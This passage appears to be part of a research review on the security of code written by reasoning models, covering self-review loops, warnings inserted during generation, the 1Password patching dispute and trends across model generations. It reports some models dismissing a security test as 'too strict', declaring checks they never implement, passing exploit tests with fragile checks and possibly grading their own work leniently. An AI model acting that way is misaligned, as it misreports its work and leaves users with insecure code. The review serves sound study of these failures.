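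This search is even cruder than the one in *Décalage*. It misses a trace that discusses SQL injection without using either word stem, but counts one that merely names Java's `SecureRandom` class. *SecPI* used separate word lists for general and specific mentions of security. On CWEval with a neutral prompt, 40–55% of the traces of four older reasoning models contained a general security word, but the traces had a matching keyword for only 14–18% of the weaknesses the tasks targeted. A general reminder raised the first range to 57–71%, but the second to only 19–22%. As with the small models, the reminder produced more mentions of security than analysis of the relevant flaw.

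Between 52% and 99.8% of the lines in the final program, depending on the model and benchmark, appear word for word in a draft within the reasoning trace. The draft closest to the final program is complete 45% to 89% of the way through the trace. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) that follow this draft. In principle, a model could use them to find its mistakes.

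Models sometimes fixed their own vulnerable drafts without outside help, as happened in 45 cases. But the researchers' scanner also flagged the drafts of 299 programs that the models went on to deliver with a vulnerability. The 45 may be an undercount, because the scanner's rules came from finished programs and may not recognise mistakes that models usually correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 25 of the 45 and also wrote by far the most after its drafts, which suggests that longer review can help. But GLM-5.3-Flash had the lowest rates of insecure code and wrote very little after its drafts, so longer review isn't the only way to get secure code.

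### A URL check that leaves out two characters

The main example in *SecReason* shows how a model's review of its own code can fail. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was asked to write a function that builds a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied subdomain prefix. Early in its reasoning, the model noted that the characters `#` and `?` make a prefix invalid, but the check it then drafted rejected only empty prefixes and those containing slashes. It reviewed the draft, concluded that the validation was sufficient, and returned the code unchanged.

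Both missing characters end the host part of a web address. If an attacker enters their own domain name followed by `#`, the trusted domain that the program adds afterwards no longer affects where the address leads. Any server that fetches the address will contact the attacker's machine.

The trace already contained the information needed to fix the check. When the model reviewed its draft, it considered the cases the draft handled but did not return to the list it had written earlier.

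The researchers then told Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4 that the code would run in production under strict security requirements, and asked them to re-read the draft and fix any weaknesses. They used only tasks on which the model had produced insecure code at least once in five unaided attempts. Of 765 runs, 187 still ended in working but insecure code. The researchers read all 187 traces, and in 72% of them the model had identified the vulnerability. In the other 28%, the model reviewed unrelated risks and missed it.

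### Warnings inserted during generation

The model drafts code in its reasoning before delivering it, so the researchers could test the effect of interrupting that reasoning with a warning. Their system scans each statement of the draft as the model writes it. When a security rule matches, the system pauses the model and adds a short message to the trace with the type of flaw, the offending code and a suggested fix. The model then resumes. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in secure, working code on the same selected tasks.

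| Model and benchmark | No help | Told to review its draft | Weakness and fixes in the prompt | Warning after delivery | Warning during generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, CWEval | 14.4 | 66.2 | 87.7 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.6, SecCodeBench | 10.8 | 57.4 | 64.6 | 67.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemma-4, CWEval | 4.5 | 63.9 | 91.0 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Gemma-4, SecCodeBench | 8.6 | 55.5 | 67.7 | 77.3 | 81.4 |

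The timing of the warning made little difference to security. Warnings during generation did at most six points better than the same warnings after delivery. The later warnings used 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens because the model had to rewrite its whole answer.

The warning's content mattered more. Warnings during generation that left out the suggested fix still led to secure, working code in about 60% of Qwen3.6's runs and 62% of Gemma-4's, compared with 13% and 7% with no help. So in many cases the models could supply a defence once a warning identified the line and the type of flaw. With the suggested fix, the figures were 80.5% and 88.3%, so for some flaws the models also needed to be told what to do.

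These results depend on a nearly perfect scanner, and a real one would do much worse. A language model wrote the scanner's rules using insecure programs from the same tasks. When the researchers built the rules from half of the tasks, the scanner caught 97% of the insecure programs on those tasks but 7% on the rest. With standard rules from Semgrep, a widely used static analyser, the share of secure, working code was 28% for Qwen3.6 and 23% for Gemma-4, mainly because most insecure programs triggered no warning.

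The researchers also triggered false warnings on 15 tasks where the models' code was safe. In a sample of 93 such runs, the models rejected the warning as mistaken in 45%, checked the suggested fix against their plan in 38%, and carried on without comment in 17%. When a false warning came as a new instruction after the models had delivered their code, the models accepted it 75% of the time, and needless changes broke working code more often.

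### Never mentioned, not implemented or implemented wrongly

Vulnerable code can follow a trace that never mentions security. *SecPI* asked QwQ 32B, an older reasoning model, for a function that greets a user by name on a web page. Under a neutral prompt, the trace covered only whether the greeting would display properly, and the code let the user name carry a script into the page. Going by the two word stems in *SecReason*, about two thirds of the insecure programs have traces that never mention security, but so do 57% of the secure ones, so the omission is a poor sign of insecure code.

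In other traces, the model names a defence that the code doesn't contain. Examples include the HTML validator that approves everything and Kabanov's planning notes, which name the right defence before the vulnerable code. Wu and colleagues had security experts examine 120 failed attempts by six large models, and found that GLM-5.3 sometimes declared a check and never called it. When Kimi K3's own tests exposed a security problem, the model rejected the fix on the grounds that "the test is too strict". Some of the 187 traces in *SecReason* include a similar refusal, on the grounds that nobody had asked for the protection or that another part of the system would provide it.

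A model may also attempt the defence and get it wrong. After a general reminder, QwQ 32B's reasoning did cover security in the greeting task, but its code only stripped spaces from the user name, which stops no attack. In *SecReason*, one program blocked requests to private network addresses but still followed redirects automatically, so an outside server could redirect it to an internal one. Patir and colleagues call such code "compliant but vulnerable". A word search would count these programs as having a defence, and only an exploit test or a careful reader would find the problem.

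The boundary between refused and incomplete defences isn't always clear. The URL function has a check, so its defence is incomplete, but the code never implements the rule about `#` and `?`. *SecReason* counts both kinds together in its 72%, so the share of each is unknown.

A security reminder seems to change how models fail. With neutral prompts, most insecure traces never mention security, but when the model is told to review its draft, most insecure traces identify the flaw. These findings come from different tests, with only partly overlapping models and tasks, so they can't measure the size of the change. They do suggest that when code is still insecure after a reminder, the model has often named a defence but failed to implement it. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) also found mismatches between claim and implementation in general coding tasks, so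 the problem isn't limited to security.

### Whether the reasoning produced the code

A model's reasoning is text that it generates, and its code can match that text without depending on it, so a trace may not show how the model arrived at the code. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes reasoning through which the prompt influences the answer from reasoning that the model bypasses by going straight from prompt to answer. For example, a model asked to allocate an array might reproduce the usual `malloc` line because that line is so common in its training data, regardless of what it has just written about overflow.

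To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the result changes too, because comparing the trace with the code can't separate them. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) did this with a task close to programming. Twelve models traced the variables in a short Python function step by step and then gave its output. The researchers altered one value in the trace and asked for the output again.

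Qwen3-235B's original answer agreed with its own trace in 74% of cases, but it both agreed at first and followed the altered trace in only 16%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 60% and 43%. Ignoring a false value is not necessarily a mistake, since the model could still read the function, but it suggests that a model can write out each step and then work out the answer some other way.

How much the reasoning affects the answer also depends on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B. The model then gave a wrong answer in 4% of cases on school mathematics, where it was usually right, and in 41% on a much harder set of reasoning problems. If coding works the same way, the reasoning may have least influence on routine functions that a model can write without relying on it, though neither experiment involved writing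 code.

How much a stated reasoning step affects the answer also depends on model size. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activity at a stated step with activity from a run in which that step had a different result. The final answer changed as predicted for 77% of the steps in a model with 4 billion parameters, but for only 55% in one with 1.7 billion. In the smaller model, the rate fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones. These were artificial look-up puzzles, but the smaller model is about the size of those in *Décalage*, which is another reason not to treat those models' explanations as the cause of their code. Mahmud and colleagues make no causal claim, and describe the reasoning only as text that the model wrote before the code.

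The inserted warnings in *SecReason* show that text in a trace can change the code that follows. But those warnings were instructions to fix a specific line, and the model did not write them. To test whether the model's own reasoning also affects the code, researchers would have to delete the sentence that names a defence and see whether the defence disappears from the program. Neither *SecReason* nor *Décalage* includes that experiment.

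A reasoning trace can be evidence of knowledge even if it didn't produce the code. When Qwen3.6 wrote that `#` and `?` make a prefix invalid, it showed that it could state the relevant rule for that task. A phrase like "validate the input" is much weaker evidence, because small models add such phrases whether or not the requirement involves security.

A model may also know about a defence that its trace doesn't mention. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer, and some functions in *Décalage* contained checks that didn't appear in the reasoning. The reasons a model gives for leaving out a defence should be read with similar caution. If it writes that nobody asked for the protection, that may be why it left the protection out, or it may be justifying code it would have written anyway.

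## Self-review and repair loops

A model that can find flaws in finished code could make up for writing them by reviewing its own program. For this to work, it must also fix the flaws it finds and avoid damaging code that was already safe. Simple arithmetic shows how much each of these abilities matters, and several experiments give rough values for them.

### One round of review and revision

The model first writes a program, then reviews it for security problems in response to a second prompt. If the review reports any, the model receives a third prompt containing its review and a request for a corrected version. The loop can repeat on each new version until it reaches a fixed number of rounds, a review reports no problems, or the program passes an outside test. Researchers often call this recursive criticism and improvement. *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation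 with GPT Models* (2025) runs it for up to three rounds.

Let r be the chance that the model repairs a flaw it has flagged, and d the chance that it adds a flaw when it edits a safe program. With v, h and f as the vulnerability, hit and false-alarm rates, the share of programs still vulnerable after one round is

v(1 − hr) + (1 − v)fd

A vulnerable program becomes safe only if the review flags it and the repair succeeds, which has probability hr, so it stays vulnerable with probability 1 − hr. A safe program becomes vulnerable only if a false alarm leads to an edit that adds a flaw, which has probability fd. The formula does not account for whether the edited programs still work.

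Take the invented reviewer from the first section, with v = 0.40, h = 0.80 and f = 0.30, and suppose that r = 0.60 and d = 0.05. Out of 1,000 programs, 400 are vulnerable. The review flags 320 of them and the model repairs 192, which leaves 208. The review also flags 180 of the 600 safe programs, and editing these makes nine of them vulnerable. After one round, 217 programs are vulnerable, so the rate has fallen from 40% to 21.7%.

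Better detection alone would not improve this very much. A reviewer that caught every flaw would still leave 16.9% of the programs vulnerable, because 40% of the repairs fail. Keeping the detection rate at 80% and raising the repair success rate to 80% would leave 15.3% vulnerable.

### More rounds, and when to stop

If the reviewer's misses are independent from one round to the next, a second round lowers the rate from 21.7% to about 12.5%. Further rounds help less and less, and the rate levels off at about 3%, where the edits add as many flaws as the repairs remove.

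Now suppose the reviewer misses the same flaws every time. Then 80 of the 1,000 programs (8%) stay vulnerable however many times the loop runs. After two rounds, failed repairs leave another 51 vulnerable, for a total of about 13%, not counting any flaws the edits added.

The stopping rule can have a similar effect. The 12.5% figure applies when the second round reviews every program again, including those that passed the first review. A loop that stops as soon as a review finds nothing would leave the 80 flaws missed in the first review in place. With the same rates and independent misses, about 15.7% of the programs would still be vulnerable after two rounds.

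Real misses probably fall between the two extremes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites tests by Ullah and colleagues in which trivial renaming changed GPT-4's verdict in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. Some of that older model's misses must therefore have depended on incidental details, and a second review of a slightly different version might have caught them. But the same instability can make the model pass code it had correctly flagged.

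In CoV-Eval, GPT-4o flagged 68 of its 88 programs labelled vulnerable and 87 of its 236 labelled safe. It could repair about 49% of its vulnerable programs. If that rate also holds for the 68 it flagged, one round of review and repair would fix about 33 programs. The round would do more harm than good only if editing the 87 falsely flagged programs added a flaw to more than 33 of them, or 38%. That seems unlikely, so even a reviewer with many false alarms can be useful when more than a quarter of the code is vulnerable.

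When few programs are vulnerable, even a low rate of newly added flaws can cancel most of the benefit of a review round. Rahman and colleagues found that 6% of Claude Opus 5's working programs failed security tests. With the other illustrative values unchanged, one round would lower that rate to about 4.5%. If one edit in ten added a flaw instead of one in twenty, the benefit would almost disappear.

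### Recursive criticism in 2024

*Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) compared seven prompts on 150 security-sensitive Python tasks. In the version with self-review, the model wrote the code, looked for security problems in it and then improved it once. The table shows how many weaknesses the Bandit scanner found, with the average per valid program in brackets.

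| Model | Neutral prompt | Asked for secure code | Asked for secure code, then reviewed and revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 78 (0.60) | 60 (0.49) | 56 (0.45) |
| GPT-3.5 | 85 (0.59) | 70 (0.48) | 58 (0.42) |
| GPT-4 | 109 (0.76) | 98 (0.66) | 38 (0.27) |

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of the field, repeats the usual summary of this result, that self-review cut GPT-4's weaknesses by 77.55%. That figure exaggerates the effect of the review in two ways. First, it counts weaknesses per line of code, and the revised programs averaged 40 lines, compared with 17 for the neutral prompt. Weaknesses per program fell by 65%. Second, the comparison starts from the neutral prompt, although the first request in the self-review version already asked for secure code. Compared with that request alone, review and revision lowered weaknesses per program by 60%.

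A 60% reduction is still large and unlikely to be due to chance. If weaknesses behaved like the vulnerable programs in the formula, the reduction would correspond to an hr slightly above 0.6, compared with 0.48 in the illustration. The differences for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were not statistically significant, so the loop may need a model reasonably good at both reviewing and repairing.

A single sentence in the prompt, asking GPT-4 for code that prevents the top weaknesses in the CWE catalogue, achieved part of the same improvement without any review. Bandit found 67 weaknesses in the resulting code. Tony and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in weaknesses per line between this prompt and the full loop.

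The study provides little evidence about how often the loop breaks working programs. Tony and colleagues read the programs to check that they were complete and matched the task, but did not run tests on them. They judged 143 of GPT-4's 150 revised programs valid, about as many as with the neutral prompt. KAUGE's functional tests showed that the same technique broke so many of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's programs that the model's joint pass rate did not improve. Bandit's results closely matched a manual check of 315 programs, although Bandit, like CodeQL, can miss flaws that a revision hides without fixing.

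Tony and colleagues had also planned to test a method that keeps revising until the answer stops changing. In a trial with GPT-3, the code was still changing after five rounds, so they dropped the method. With this stopping rule, the loop may never end for code.

### Ten rounds of improving secure code

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They started with ten C and Java programs that scanners and expert reviewers had found free of vulnerabilities, covering jobs such as password storage and database queries. They asked GPT-4o to improve each program ten times, feeding each version into the next request. They did this four times for each program, asking for faster code, more features, better security, or simply better code. The researchers checked the resulting 400 versions with scanners and by hand.

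| Instruction in every round | Vulnerabilities found | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Improve efficiency | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve this code" | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. The paper's headline finding is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The baseline for this percentage is unclear, because the original programs had no vulnerabilities and the paper does not give the underlying counts.

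Most of the damage came from requests that had nothing to do with security. When GPT-4o was asked to speed up a memory allocation function, it removed the bounds checks in the first round. By the seventh, it had built its own memory pool, which let the program use memory after releasing it. When it was asked only to improve some database code, it dropped the protection against SQL injection in the second round. These cases show that later edits can remove a defence, which is a risk in everyday development, but they don't test self-review.

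The security run is closer to a review loop, and it produced only 38 of the 387 vulnerabilities. Some came from GPT-4o replacing standard cryptographic functions with its own versions, or adding layers of encryption that did not fit together. The code became more secure overall in 27% of the rounds, mostly in the first three rounds, but later rounds cancelled out these gains.

The design made a good result for the loop almost impossible. All the programs were secure at first, so v was 0 and the first round had nothing to repair. The instruction also asked for an improvement every time, which amounts to a false-alarm rate of 100%. That leaves only d in the formula. The experiment shows that repeatedly editing secure code can damage it, which is compatible with Tony and colleagues' finding that one revision of flawed code can help. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) describes similar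 damage in a study by Chong and colleagues, where GPT-4o often added vulnerabilities to previously safe code when asked to fix its own bugs.

Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three rounds before a person reviews the code. Human review is sensible, but their data don't support a limit of three, because they found a clear difference between the first three rounds and the last three but none between neighbouring rounds. They also link vulnerabilities to rising code complexity, but the regression behind this treats all 400 versions as independent, although each was made by revising the one before it. A better rule for a repair loop is to let the reviewer leave the code unchanged.

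### The dispute over 1Password's patches

Patching tests measure only the repair step, because the model is told about the vulnerability in advance. In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published the most widely reported test of this kind. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Google Chrome. They chose vulnerabilities whose official fixes had to change several files, functions or code paths.

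1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested models with varying degrees of freedom and different prompts, some of which contained deliberately wrong guidance. The study excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches generated because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix. Of the remaining patches, 26.0% removed the vulnerability without side effects, 20.1% removed it but wrongly changed how the software behaved, and 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

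Trail of Bits, a security company, responded that the benchmark "misrepresents AI patching". It objected that some prompts specified the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises these criticisms. Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task.

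A patch can block an exploit without keeping the software working as before, so it is fairer to compare the 86% with the share of all patches that removed the original vulnerability than with the 26%. On 1Password's grading, that share is at least 46.1% and at most about 51%, which assumes that every patch that added a new vulnerability also removed the old one. Some of the remaining difference must come from patches that stop the known attack but leave the vulnerability open to other attacks. The rest may come from the choice of patches, since 3,067 is only about half of the 6,080 that 1Password graded.

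The criticism of the prompts is fair if the 26% is meant to show what these models can do. 1Password reports success rates of 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance, and now accepts that its constraints may have limited the results. The size of the effect is uncertain, because flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a polemical blog post that draws on the original paper, gives 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong. The 65.0% and the 31% presumably come from different sets of patches or definitions of success. If the higher figure is closer to what a well-informed developer would get, bad information explains much of the low average.

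The grading also had problems, which probably made the models look better than they were. The same two models graded the patches, and according to flyingpenguin, their grades agreed with the researchers' own review in only 65.9% of cases. For the Linux flaw, 248 patches contained an off-by-one error, but the graders caught it in only 24, perhaps because the official fix they used as an answer key contained the same error. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that introduced a new vulnerability from the reported 4.5% to about 8%.

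*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) also points out arithmetic errors in the study and missing references to earlier work. 1Password and Trail of Bits both have a stake in the outcome, since 1Password used the paper to launch its research team and Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a patching initiative that the paper criticises. The study has no human baseline, which matters because the Linux maintainers' own first fix was defective.

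Neither number is a good general estimate of r. Wheeler describes a separate 2026 benchmark, PatchBench, which is designed to prevent memorised fixes for C and C++ vulnerabilities and to check that a patch removes the whole vulnerability. The best agent solved 59% of the 213 tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports correct patches for about 45 of 63 vulnerabilities with the best set-ups. These tests use large existing projects, so repairs should be easier in a short program that the model has just written. Livshits notes that most known security fixes change only one or two lines.

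### Why blocking the exploit is not enough

An exploit is one input that reaches a flaw along one path, so a patch can block the exploit and leave the flaw, as in 1Password's Spring AI case. The vulnerable software passed users' text to a component that evaluates expressions and can run code. Both models often escaped certain characters in the text, which may block the exploit given in the prompt but leaves the dangerous component in place, where a differently written input might reach it. A proper fix replaces the component with a restricted version. More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as fixing the vulnerability had weaknesses of this sort.

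A patch may also close one path to the flaw and overlook another, or move the flaw elsewhere. In the Chrome case, flyingpenguin reports that around 40% of the patches that used the right overall design moved the vulnerability into a callback, a function that runs later. Sometimes the easiest way to block an exploit is to reject legitimate input as well, and a patch that does this would pass a test that only runs the attack.

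Stricter benchmarks therefore add other checks. Meta's AutoPatchBench contains 136 real bugs in C and C++ (Help Net Security, *AutoPatchBench*, 2025). It first checks that the patched program builds and no longer crashes on the input that triggered the bug. It then runs the program on many more inputs and compares its state after the patched function returns with the state that a trusted fix produces. This can expose incomplete fixes and unwanted changes in behaviour. The comparison still depends on the trusted fix being correct, and the faulty official fix for Linux shows that it may not be.

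If the model sees the exploit test in a repair loop and can keep revising its code until the test passes, the test no longer independently measures whether the code is secure. Mierczuk and colleagues describe patches that passed the tests by adding fragile checks without fixing the cause. Some attacks should stay hidden from the model until the loop has finished.

### A fresh session, another model or an outside tool

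When a model reviews its code in the same conversation, its earlier reasoning is still in the context, including any wrong conclusion that a check was sufficient. A fresh session removes that text, but the model's training is the same. A fresh session plausibly helps, but none of the experiments above compares the two with everything else held constant. Kabanov's separate review step brought a modest gain, but it wasn't compared with a review in the same session.

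Ghanem explains with a formula why a reviewer's general hit rate can be misleading. Let b(x) be the chance that the writer introduces a flaw in task x, and t(x) the chance that the reviewer misses it. Across all tasks, the share of programs with a flaw that gets past both is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The first part is the rate that independent mistakes would produce. The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss flaws in the same tasks where the writer tends to make them. Suppose a writer puts flaws in 40% of its programs and a reviewer misses 20% of flaws in general. If their mistakes were independent, 8% of the programs would be flawed and pass review. If the reviewer misses 40% of this particular writer's flaws, the figure is 16%. The h in the loop formula must therefore be measured on the writer's own flaws, since a rate measured on someone else's code could be too high.

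Using a different model may reduce this overlap, but choosing one from another company doesn't guarantee it, because competing companies train their models on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which made broadly the same mistakes at similar rates. He also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Neither result directly measures whether one model misses the flaws that another writes, and Ghanem presents shared failure across writing, reviewing and attacking as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

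Scanners, exploit tests and proofs work differently from a language model, so they can catch flaws that every model overlooks. In Gong and colleagues' study, scanner feedback helped GPT-4 repair more of its own flawed programs, though the model also had more attempts. In *SecReason*, scanner warnings given after the model delivered its code worked better than telling it to review its own work, but the scanner had rules written for those tasks. Outside tools help mainly with the flaws they can detect, and a loop that relies on one will stop when that tool finds nothing more.

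Livshits doubts that any combination of AI reviewers and AI attackers is enough. The most important flaws often appear only under rare chains of conditions, and a failed search is weak evidence that there are none. He prefers to enforce security rules while the model generates the code. His argument is a good reason not to treat a clean review as proof of security, but a weaker reason to skip the review, because a loop that removes half the common flaws is useful even if it misses the rare ones.

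Neither another model nor a scanner can supply a missing requirement, such as which fields are private. A person who knows the policy can, but Ghanem warns that people judge less independently if they read the model's verdict first.

### Do models go easier on their own code?

Ghanem cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges recognise and prefer text they generated. There is less evidence on whether models favour their own output in security reviews, and it is mixed.

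In CoV-Eval, GPT-4o missed a much larger share of its own vulnerable programs than of Copilot's. It also raised far fewer false alarms on its own code, so it was less likely to flag that code whether or not the code was vulnerable. A bias toward its own code could explain this, but so could its code being cleaner than Copilot's or a difference between the prompts.

In Gong and colleagues' yes-or-no test, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 was noticeably less accurate in judging its own programs than those by other models, so there was no evidence that either was lenient toward its own code.

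Mierczuk and colleagues found a systematic difference in how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 graded their own patches, even in a fresh session. To compensate, they had both models grade every patch and averaged the two grades. The difference could mean that one model favours its own work, or that one grades everything more strictly. Averaging can't correct a mistake that both models make, such as missing the off-by-one error in the Linux patches.

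## Whether newer models write safer code as they get better at finding flaws

Since 2024, models have become better at finding flaws in code, which makes self-review more effective, and they also write fewer flaws, which makes it less necessary. Two series of tests give successive models the same coding tasks, but there is much less evidence on how well models find flaws, and neither series measures both skills.

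### Three generations of models on CWEval

In an October 2026 study, de Moura and colleagues compared 32 models from seven families on CWEval's 119 tasks, using neutral prompts and 100 attempts per task. They tested three successive releases of each family's flagship, plus cheaper or smaller "compact" models where a family had them.

Their main measure, the functionality-security gap, is the share of all programs that work but fail the exploit tests. It differs from the recognition-generation gap because it concerns only writing code. Among the newest flagship models, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

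The table shows how this share changed from each family's first release, in percentage points. With 50 attempts, this is the share of tasks for which a model wrote working code at least once but never a secure version. "n.s." means the change was not statistically significant.

| Family | Flagships, oldest to newest | One attempt: middle release | One attempt: newest release | 50 attempts: newest release |
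|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5 | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V3.2, V4 Pro | −1.1 (n.s.) | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M2.5, M3 | +1.0 (n.s.) | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3 Coder, Qwen 3.5 | +0.5 (n.s.) | −5.0 | −3.3 (n.s.) |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 4.7, GLM 5.2 | −1.4 (n.s.) | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.7 Code | +0.5 (n.s.) | −3.7 | n.s. |
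| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | −6.5 | −2.7 (n.s.) | −10.7 |

Every model family improved on at least one of the two measures, and in every family the newest flagship wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first flagship did. Moonshot's improvement is the least certain. The study tested 28 such changes, so one or two would probably pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if nothing had changed.

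The families' releases also span very different lengths of time, 26 months for OpenAI's three and less than six for MiniMax's, so the table doesn't show which company is improving fastest.

Google's small change understates a real improvement. The share of Gemini's programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and only programs that work can count as working but insecure. Among working programs, the insecure share fell from about 44% to about 30%. Any measure based on all programs can understate progress like this when models are quickly getting better at writing working code. SecurityBrief reports that in Kabanov's study, for example, the newest models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation.

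All of OpenAI's improvement came with GPT-5, and the share rose slightly afterwards. GPT-5 reasons before answering and GPT-4o does not, so reasoning may account for part of the change. But it can't fully explain the wider trend, because all three DeepSeek flagships ran without reasoning and still improved. *Smarter, but Not Safer*, an earlier study of 12 models by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, supports this. They turned reasoning off for GPT-5.2, yet the GPT family's share still fell from 36.0% to 14.4% over its four versions, according to de Moura and colleagues.

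Cannavale and colleagues nevertheless called the progress of GPT and Claude marginal and found none for Llama, the only open-weight family they tested. Their main results allow ten attempts per task, which makes it harder to see whether a typical single answer changed in quality. The larger study also found that open-weight families can improve as much as proprietary ones, so Llama's results do not represent open-weight models in general.

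CWEval is older than most of the models, so some of them may have been trained on its tasks. That could have inflated the measured improvement, but it wouldn't explain the weaknesses that persist.

### Compact models and lost defences

Choosing a compact model sometimes makes the code less secure. Of 22 comparisons between a compact model and its flagship, 13 showed no significant difference, and the compact model did worse in eight of the other nine. Among the newest releases, the share of programs that worked but were insecure was 6.3 percentage points higher for the compact GPT-5.6 Luna than for the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5.9 points higher for DeepSeek V4 Flash than for V4 Pro. V4 Flash wrote working code almost as often as V4 Pro, so functional tests would have shown little sign of the difference in security.

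Gemini 3.7 Flash was the exception, with a share 4.8 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But Flash came out six months later, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of a newer generation.

An upgrade can also bring back flaws that an older model avoided. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weakness types that de Moura and colleagues examined closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated integer overflow, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of it among the newest models. Qwen 3 Coder was clearly less secure than the releases before and after it on six types. It is specialised for code and is the only one of the three Qwen flagships that doesn't reason, so either difference could be responsible.

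One of these regressions came from writing more capable code. For a text-search task, older models wrote code that searched for the user's text literally. Code from the newest Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships treats the text as a regular expression, a pattern that allows more flexible searches. An attacker who controls both the pattern and the text being searched can choose a combination that takes extremely long to process. A user might prefer the newer function, but it creates a risk that the simpler version didn't have.

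Several weakness types were tested with only one or two tasks, so these results may not apply to other code. Log injection is a more consistent failure. It occurs when a program writes a user's text to a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries. Almost every working program had this flaw, regardless of the model's family, size or generation, although one extra step would have prevented it.

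Libraries also affect how secure a model appears to be. When programs had to verify a signed token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library requires the programmer to specify the signing algorithm before decoding a token, so nearly every Python program included the protection.

### Veracode's series

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, has tested models since 2025 on 80 short tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. Each task is a function with a missing part, which the model can fill in securely or insecurely. There are 20 tasks for each of four weaknesses: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and weak cryptography.

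The first edition of Veracode's report, announced in *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), found flaws in 45% of cases, so about 55% were secure. The average secure share was still about 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and was 56% that July. It reached 62% in October 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73% (Veracode, 2026).

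The July average covers 11 models and the October average covers 18. Only Qwen3.7-Max appears in both, and it scored 50% each time. The six-point rise could therefore reflect both better models and a different choice of models.

The top score rose only from 72%, which Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini, to 73% a year later. Each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points, so the gain is at most about one task. Veracode calls 73% a record but gives the previous high as 68%, not 72%. In the same 2025 test, GPT-5 scored 70% and a version without reasoning scored 52%, which supports the idea that reasoning helped OpenAI's models on CWEval.

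Veracode attributes most of the latest gain to better results on cross-site scripting, where a program inserts a user's text into a web page without making it harmless. The published success rates by weakness are 87% for cryptography, 84% for SQL injection, 18% for cross-site scripting and 13% for log injection. Each weakness has the same number of tasks, but these rates average about 50%, not 62%, so they probably pool all the models tested since the series began.

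If so, the new models improved more at avoiding cross-site scripting than the rise in the average from 15% to 18% suggests. To raise the average of a pool of 100 to 150 models by that much, the 18 new models would have to avoid the flaw in roughly 30% to 45% of tasks. This rough estimate fits the 62% overall average much better than 18% does.

Veracode has changed its explanation for these results. In July, its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) attributed the poor results on both cross-site scripting and log injection to an "architectural limitation", because a model writing one function has no information about where the data comes from. In October, after results on cross-site scripting had improved, the company described it as the easiest weakness to fix through pattern recognition. The original explanation was too pessimistic about at least cross-site scripting.

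The design of the tasks may partly explain the results. Veracode deliberately avoided variable names that would make it obvious whether a value came from a user, so in some tasks a reviewer who saw only the same function might not be able to tell whether it had a flaw. A cautious programmer would make the value safe anyway, but a model's failure to do so is weaker evidence that it ignored a danger it could recognise.

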